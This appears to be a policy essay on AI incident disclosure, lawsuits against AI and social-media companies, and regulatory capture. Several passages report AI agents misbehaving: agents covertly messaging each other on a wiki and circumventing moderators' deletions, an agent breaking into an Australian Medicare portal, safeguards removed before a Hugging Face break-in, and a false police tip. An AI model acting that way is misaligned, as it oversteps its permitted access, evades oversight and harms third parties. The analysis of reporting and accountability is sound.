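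The European rules have a similar gap. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German-language wiki and filled it with messages to one another. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports roughly 18,000 posts and notes that the EU code's deadlines for security breaches and serious harm do not clearly cover such an event. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI kept quiet until outside researchers published their findings. It then said the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

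That is a weak reason for silence, since a reporting system exists to detect repetition. To its credit, OpenAI has since gone further than the law demands. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discusses one report that the AI Act may not have required. In September the company also set itself deadlines of six business days for publishing straightforward cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. Any employee can propose a case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against publishing it.

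The slowest track thus covers the cases in which somebody outside the company most needs to know.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's agents entered outside systems, including an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

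The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching through "billions" of past agent runs, so detection took up to 54 days. The company then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. It sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The warning took nine days in all to get from that inbox to the prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity and AI safety officials.

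Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026). The criticism is fair for the 29 days between OpenAI learning of the breach and reporting it. If California's rule had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, though to an office in California rather than to Australia. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the breach, because both deadlines are counted from when the company knows.

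A company can therefore meet every deadline while monitoring its agents badly, and monitoring them better would give it more to report. Requiring monitoring would help, just as requiring tests helps when a duty to disclose would otherwise discourage testing. OpenAI has said publicly that it now checks all its training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour, but no American law requires it or its competitors to do so.

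The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. A regulator that wants early warnings needs to make sure companies know where to send reports and have staff who read them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the main American system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars to run over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger.

### Rewarding early reports

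Bommasani and colleagues point out that even compulsory systems suffer from under-reporting, and suggest combining them with safe harbours, which reduce the punishment for people who report promptly. Aviation has the best-known example. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines' pilots.

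The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power over pilots and removes names from the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years cannot use it.

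The timing differs from that of the EPA's deal with the chemical companies, and this difference matters for AI. Pilots have to report within days, before they know whether anyone will find out, while the chemical companies got their discount for studies they had held for years.

In an AI version, developers could confidentially report near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment without doing damage, within days of discovering them. The body receiving the reports could remove the company's name and warn other developers. Britain's AI Security Institute might suit this role, since it has the technical staff and no power to punish anyone. A separate rule would still require developers to report serious harm, with large fines for failing to do so. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar mixture of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a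 short list of reportable events that officials extend as they learn.

AI companies have less reason to report problems than pilots, who may die in the next crash. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work best where the regulator and the industry share an interest in avoiding the harm. Developers share the regulator's interest in keeping agents from escaping, because one company's accident can bring restrictions on all of them. They have much less interest in admitting that a popular chatbot worsens some users' delusions, so a government would need to search other records itself for harms of that kind, as the FDA has done since Vioxx.

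## Lawsuits where regulation is weak

The FDA couldn't make Merck run a heart trial of Vioxx, but patients could sue the company. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from tens of thousands of them. Injured people can take a company to court even when no agency has authority over its product. American courts have therefore done much of the governing of cigarettes and social media. States and private plaintiffs are now suing AI companies as well.

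### What a court can and cannot do

A judge can order a company to hand over its internal documents, as happened when Robert Bilott sued DuPont. A jury can award damages for harm that had cost the company nothing. A judgment or settlement can also require the company to change its behavior, in more detail than most legislatures would attempt.

But a claim for damages normally has to wait until somebody is hurt, and the victim must then show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. If a product multiplies the risk of a disease by *r*, it caused a share (*r* − 1)/*r* of the cases among its users. In Hammond and Horn's figures, *r* is about 10 for cigarettes and lung cancer, so smoking caused roughly 90% of smokers' lung cancers. If an app instead raised the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 11%, it would have caused one case in eleven. No depressed teenager could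 win on those statistics alone, even if the app had caused a hundred thousand cases.

A company also can't pay out more than it owns. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and for most of the past thirty years the trust that compensates its victims has paid a tenth or less of the value of their claims. This limit weakens the incentive to take care. For example, a company worth $500 billion might face a 1% chance of causing an accident that would do $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it would save money by skipping a $10 billion precaution that would eliminate the risk.

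### Forty years without paying a smoker

Smokers and their families filed more than 800 claims against cigarette companies between 1954 and 1994, and the companies paid no damages on any of them. The companies disputed that smoking had caused the illnesses, and they told juries that everyone knew the risks and that smokers had chosen to take them.

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey sued cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury ordered one company, Liggett, to pay her husband $400,000, the first such award against a cigarette maker, although it found her 80% responsible for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court let fraud claims continue but held that federal labelling law pre-empted others, including claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings. The family dropped the case that year. A lawyer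 for R. J. Reynolds had explained in an internal memo that the company won such cases by making the other side spend all its money.

In May 1994, Mississippi avoided both problems by suing tobacco companies for the cost of treating poor smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme. The companies could not argue that the state had accepted the risk by choosing to smoke. The state also aimed to prove the extra cost across thousands of patients, so it would not have to show which of them would have stayed healthy without cigarettes. Private law firms paid for much of the work in return for a share of any money recovered. More than 40 states eventually sued.

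Minnesota did the most to make the documents public. Its lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages, and the judge ordered the companies to release about 39,000 documents that they had claimed were confidential legal advice. The companies settled with Minnesota in May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating.

### What the 1998 settlement bought

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four states had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and to continue for as long as they sell cigarettes. They also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and most sports sponsorship, closed the Tobacco Institute and the research council that had succeeded their 1954 committee, and paid for a foundation to discourage smoking. They had to put the documents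 from the lawsuits online, and the University of California, San Francisco now keeps them in a public archive of more than 14 million documents.

The annual payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, so they work like a tax. At first they came to about 35 cents for each packet sold in America, and the companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents. Smokers therefore paid for most of the settlement, but higher prices also deter smoking, especially among the young. The share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. States were raising cigarette taxes in the same years, so the settlement caused only part of the decline.

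It also gave the states a stake in the companies' survival. They spent under 4% of the money they received between 2000 and 2005 on tobacco control, and some borrowed against future payments. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, more than thirty attorneys general asked for a smaller one because they feared the company would go bankrupt and stop paying them.

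The federal government sued the tobacco companies separately in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote for organised crime. It asked for $280 billion of past profits, but in 2005 an appeals court held that the law allowed only orders to prevent future wrongdoing. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler therefore awarded no damages, but she ordered the companies to publish statements admitting the facts about smoking and nicotine. The companies fought over the wording until November 2017, when the first statements appeared.

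### Settlements that hide the hazard

The tobacco documents are public because states insisted on it, but private plaintiffs often have a reason to agree to secrecy. Suppose a victim has a claim worth $1 million, and publicity would lead 50 other people to bring similar claims. The company would pay up to $51 million to keep the case quiet, and the victim gains from any offer above $1 million. A secret settlement between those amounts benefits both, at the expense of the other 50 victims and anyone who keeps buying the product.

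During the 1990s, Firestone quietly settled lawsuits over tyres that came apart at speed. By 1996 several plaintiffs' lawyers had recognised the pattern, but they didn't tell the federal safety regulator because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would damage their cases. Most of the roughly 200 deaths later linked to the tyres happened after the lawyers had recognised the pattern and before the recall in August 2000.

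Secrecy can also help a false alarm spread. Dow Corning, a maker of silicone breast implants, lost a case in 1984, then settled it on terms that sealed its internal documents. When the documents leaked years later, they showed that the company had studied the implants poorly. Claims that the implants caused immune system diseases drove the company into bankruptcy in 1995. In 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee found no convincing evidence for those claims, although it confirmed that implants often ruptured or hardened. If the documents had been public in 1984, scientists could have begun the necessary studies earlier.

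### The way round Section 230

Social media companies had a defence that cigarette makers lacked. Section 230 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what other people post on it. Congress passed the law after a New York court ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's libel because it removed some offensive messages, which meant that a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Judges soon read the immunity broadly, and for two decades it ended most lawsuits over harmful posts.

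Plaintiffs have avoided Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, by suing over the design of the platform. In 2017 three young men died in a car crash after reaching speeds of up to 123 miles an hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Two of the families sued over the filter, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let them proceed because Snap had made the filter itself.

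Families, school districts and states brought similar claims against Meta and its competitors. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling many of the federal cases in California, ruled on the platforms' features one by one. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred claims that the companies should have limited minors' time by default or blocked their access at night. The states could also sue over Meta's own statements about safety, which Section 230 does not cover.

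Juries began to decide these cases in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for misleading consumers about children's safety. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube heavily since childhood. In August, New Mexico won a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta, according to the privacy group EPIC.

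### Meta's settlement with the states

The trial of the states' claims against Meta began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

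The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 am, and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must hide like counts from them, a setting it had left optional after Project Daisy. It cannot offer them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and it must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

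Two of these terms, the default time limit and the night-time block, closely resemble measures that the judge had said plaintiffs could not demand under Section 230. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) also reports critics' view that some terms might be unconstitutional if a legislature or court imposed them. A settlement can go further than a verdict because a company can agree to terms that no court or legislature could impose, but people outside the negotiations have no vote on it. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, the judge received the settlement at 6 am and entered it as a judgment the same day, despite doubts about teenagers whose parents would not supervise their accounts.

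The settlement is modest for Meta, averaging at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). About $5 billion of the total depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting matching restrictions and making payments of their own. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok has since copied the idea, paying Alabama $116.2 million and promising another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

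The tobacco settlement contained a near-precedent. States could lose part of their settlement money if smaller cigarette makers that had not signed took market share, unless the states passed and enforced laws making those firms pay too. Such clauses serve the companies that sign, but they also address the fair complaint that restricting one firm sends customers to another.

Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, doubts the comparison with tobacco because Meta's algorithms keep changing and exploit data about each user. Unlike a ban on cigarette billboards, which works whatever is in the cigarette, a ban on showing likes may achieve little if Meta replaces them with another signal of popularity, so its effect depends heavily on the auditor. Injured users and school districts can still sue despite the settlement (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from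 Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*).

### Suits over what AI has already done

Section 230 gives chatbot makers less protection because the company's own model writes the answers. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that courts had rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots and that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone.

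| Suit | Main allegation | Law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI and Google, from October 2024 | Chatbots harmed teenagers, some of whom died by suicide | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms |
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, 1 June | ChatGPT contributed to shootings and suicides while OpenAI called it safe | Consumer protection, public nuisance | Pending in state court |
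| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October | False claims of safety; use of children's data without proper consent | Consumer protection, privacy | Pending in eight state courts |
| California against OpenAI, 16 November | Reckless testing led to the Hugging Face break-in and other attacks | Public nuisance, unfair competition | Pending |
| Four nonprofits against five developers, 12 November | The companies are building systems they cannot control | Unfair competition | Pending |

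Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, brought the best-known claim against the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to proceed. The judge accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before any trial or appeal, so it produced no binding precedent and no public archive.

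OpenAI is contesting the same points. Three suits blame ChatGPT for helping the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it is not responsible for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree that ChatGPT is not a product, victims will have to prove negligence. A victim's widow has told the court that free-speech law can't shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

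The states have chosen an easier argument. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman brings ten counts based on consumer-protection law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

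*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examined the suits by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and others that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also allege that OpenAI made its models flattering and human-sounding to keep people using them, much as states had accused Meta of designing for compulsive use. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

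To win on the main charge, a state has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, which is easier than showing that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. Such suits discourage false reassurance, but because a company can avoid them by promising less, they may also discourage companies from voluntarily publishing safety policies.

California is suing OpenAI over a break-in that OpenAI admits happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its test environment was flawed, removed the models' safeguards anyway and broke its own internal policies. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from those practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

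The complaint's nuisance claim relies on a civil code from 1872. A public nuisance is a condition that threatens the health, safety or rights of a whole community, and a state can ask a court to end it without waiting for each victim to sue. California cities and counties sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000 and won a $1.15 billion judgment in 2014. An appeals court narrowed the judgment, and the case settled for $305 million in 2019. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to opioid sales.

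Nineteen years is far too long for AI, since the models in the July attack will be obsolete well before then. An early settlement would be quicker, and California might ask for terms like those in Meta's. The evaluators now working at OpenAI need the company's continued goodwill to examine its tests, but a court-appointed auditor would not.

### Suits over what AI might do

The nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court to prevent a future disaster, asking for an injunction but no damages. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes their aim as blocking the development of AI models. Florida made a similar request on a smaller scale in September, when it sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according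 to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

Judges are much more cautious about requests to stop an activity before it injures anyone than about claims for past injuries. In an injury claim, the court can examine what happened to a particular person and make the company pay. When nobody has been hurt yet, it has to estimate the danger, and its remedy may stop useful work because of a threat that never materialises. Judges also tend to think that elected officials should deal with dangers that fall on everybody equally.

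Federal courts require an injury that has happened or is imminent. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm gave them no right to sue. The collider has since run for years without causing the harm they feared.

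The federal rule does not bind California's courts, but the state's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is suing over. The nonprofits may therefore meet it, although lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical of suits to prevent an AI catastrophe.

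The plaintiffs in the AI case have evidence the collider's opponents lacked. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups lists past incidents, including a false tip about an unsolved murder that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the defendants on the danger. Physicists at the collider said it was safe, whereas Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. None of this shows that a particular model will cause a catastrophe, or that an order against five companies would prevent one if other developers carried on.

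Waiting to sue until after the injury is a poor alternative. The complaint cites a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Even if the victims won every case, they might collect only a small part of their losses.

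## Regulatory capture

Courts played such a large role in these cases because regulators often lacked power or did not use it. Critics commonly blame regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Engstrom (2013) complained in *Corralling Capture* that people use the idea far too loosely. In AI policy, critics accuse companies of capture both when they oppose strict rules and when they ask for them.

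### What counts as capture

Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, and it may fail. Ethyl sued to overturn the EPA's limits on lead in petrol and lost. An industry can also get the policy it wants because that policy happens to serve the public. General Motors wanted unleaded petrol to protect its catalytic converters, and the switch to unleaded lowered children's blood lead.

Agencies also fail for lack of money or staff. The EPA blamed such a shortage for not publishing more than a thousand reports of chemical risks. If that was the real reason, a larger budget would solve the problem, whereas a captured agency might spend the extra money on serving the industry better. But capture and underfunding can overlap, because an industry may lobby to keep its regulator's budget small.

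*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it must first give a defensible account of what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. One bad decision isn't enough, because the book's definition requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

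Much of the famous evidence for capture does not meet this standard. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the first federal railway regulator, predicting that the regulator would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows what one interested lawyer expected, not what the regulator did.

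According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets their definition of capture without controversy, since people disagree about what the public interest is. A standard that hardly any case can meet could excuse a lot of bad regulation, so the definition works better for grading the evidence of capture than for deciding whether a regulator was captured.

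In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm despite industry influence, and strong if it doesn't. Suppose a rule would bring benefits of $100 million and cost $40 million, but industry influence removes $25 million of the benefits. The public still gains $35 million. It would be better off without the rule only if the influence removed more than $60 million. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. If so, abolishing a captured regulator is usually a mistake.

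### Stigler and Wagner

The best-known theory of capture concerns firms that want regulation. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected firms to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it.

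By Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices and were worth about half that to the industry. The cost came to roughly $25 per American, which few people would notice or organise against, while the oil companies had a strong reason to organise because they had billions of dollars at stake.

Stigler also looked at the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railways carried goods over short distances and so faced the most competition from lorries. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore take the railway's business.

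The lorry rules are good evidence, but Stigler's general claim went well beyond them, as an essay in ProMarket argues. Later writers often inferred capture simply from who gained. Moss and Carpenter give the example of the Federal Radio Commission, which refused in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Existing stations benefited, so historians suspected them of arranging the refusal, but listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported it.

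The makers of leaded petrol, cigarettes and PFAS mostly fought regulation, whereas Stigler described industries that sought it for their own benefit. Moss and Carpenter call it corrosive capture when firms succeed in fighting regulation, and think this is now probably much more common than capture that keeps out competitors.

In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies can weaken rules by flooding an agency with information, without a bribe or even a sympathetic official. An American agency must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the significant ones. A court can overturn the rule if the agency overlooked an important objection, but a company usually can't raise an objection in court that it didn't first raise with the agency. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to submit everything they can think of, and nothing limits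 the volume. Officials have to work through it all, while groups that can't afford experts drop out, so the final rule mostly reflects the concerns of those who could afford to stay.

### Fees, jobs and expertise

In 2022 the journalist Maryanne Demasi reported in the *BMJ* that industry fees covered 65% of the FDA's drug budget and 89% of the European Medicines Agency's budget. A company pays the FDA when it applies, whatever the agency then decides, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving a drug. The fees give the industry influence less directly, because Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over how fast it will work. Until 2002 the agency also could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale.

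Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA economists disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some of it but stood by the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it is evidence about deadlines rather than fees, since a tax-funded agency might make the same mistakes under the same deadlines.

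The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had cost at most 56,000. On those figures, the fees did far more good than harm. But the estimate of the loss excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market with misleading labels, which can be enormous.

Many FDA drug reviewers later work for the drug industry. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the agency between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Companies that need the FDA's approval will pay well for people who know how it makes decisions.

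A study of American patent examiners by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that the prospect of a private-sector job changes officials' decisions. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms they might have hoped to join. However, a study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those with good prospects in private practice often enforced the law more aggressively, apparently to show their skill. An official who wants a private-sector job may therefore be lenient or tough, depending on what the future employer is looking for.

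Dependence on industry expertise is harder to measure. Wagner and two colleagues examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, it had over a hundred times as many informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups. Most of the changes it made after the comment period weakened the rules. But the EPA needed facts that only factory owners had. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, argues that relying on industry in this way can still serve the public better than banning an activity or leaving it unregulated.

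### The OxyContin label

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. Its label stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had done no study to show this, and people soon discovered that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. Purdue's sales staff used the claim to reassure doctors, and annual sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000. The FDA removed the sentence from the label in 2001. In 2007 Purdue's parent company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction.

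Curtis Wright led the FDA's medical review of OxyContin. According to a 2006 memo by federal prosecutors, Purdue employees rented a room near Wright's office and spent several days there helping to write reviews of the company's own studies. Wright left the agency in 1997 and joined Purdue the following year, with a first-year pay package of nearly $400,000. Nobody has established who wrote the sentence about abuse in the drug's label.

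The case easily meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The label promised an untested safety advantage, which a label should not do, and Purdue profited greatly from it. Purdue plainly wanted a favourable label and worked closely with the reviewer to get one.

The case for regulatory capture is weakest on causation. Wright told *Esquire* in 2017 that people at the time believed slow-release drugs were harder to abuse, and FDA officials have given a similar explanation. Purdue's earlier slow-release morphine had caused little trouble. Wright's own review also found that OxyContin had no significant advantage over ordinary oxycodone except that patients took it less often, which would be a surprising conclusion from a captured reviewer. No public evidence shows that Purdue offered him the job before the approval.

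The case is therefore strong evidence of improper closeness and fairly good evidence that Purdue captured the FDA's decision on one sentence of one label, but it is much weaker evidence about the FDA as a whole. A researcher could test for wider capture by comparing the labels of drugs whose reviewers later joined the manufacturer with those of similar drugs whose reviewers did not.

### Early evidence from AI

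Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed experts on AI policy in 17 sessions in early 2024, when no government was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU. The experts came from government, research and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a developer of such models. They named these channels of influence most often:

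| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or collaborating with academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social or technical standing of AI executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Seventeen interviews can show which channels of influence insiders notice, but not how much any of them changes policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead used news coverage of major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, many of them familiar from tobacco, drugs and oil, according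 to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News stories are good evidence of what companies try, but they rarely show what a government would have done otherwise. The OxyContin case also failed to meet that part of the standard.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to testing Wagner's theory. It covers 2,664 substantial comments that people and organisations sent to American federal agencies about AI. Companies' comments contained less technical material than those from universities and civil society groups, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were burying officials in it. At the same length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times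 as often.

Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right for the comments they studied, but their study doesn't fully test Wagner's argument. They counted citations and left out reports attached to comments, where a company would put most of its material if it wanted to overwhelm an agency. Many of the agencies were also only gathering views for guidance or a report, and companies have less reason to prepare for a lawsuit when there is no binding rule to sue over. Companies can also reach officials through lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

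### Elections and state laws

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports total spending of $79 million across 68 seats.

The money came from two opposed networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions of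 dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

The networks spent more than $20 million on a single congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent even more supporting him. Bores lost to another Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future was on the losing side of the South Carolina Senate race, the competitive general election race on which it had spent the most. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign-finance experts suggested that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

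Election results alone are a poor measure of influence, because a politician who saw $8 million spent against Bores may avoid AI regulation without ever being targeted. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one purpose of the spending. To detect this deterrent effect, a researcher would have to look at the bills that legislators stopped proposing.

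AI companies stand to gain most from the pre-emption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then ordered court challenges to state laws, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan later drafted a House bill to pre-empt state laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

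Pre-emption can have an honest purpose, since fifty different laws would be expensive to follow and a model sold in one state is on sale in all of them. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California does not require that. A national law with real audits could protect people better than the state laws it replaced. The 2025 measure, which would have replaced state laws with nothing, looks much more like the cigarette labelling act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move toward pre-emption since December 2025.

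### The government as customer

Governments both buy and regulate frontier AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

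In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

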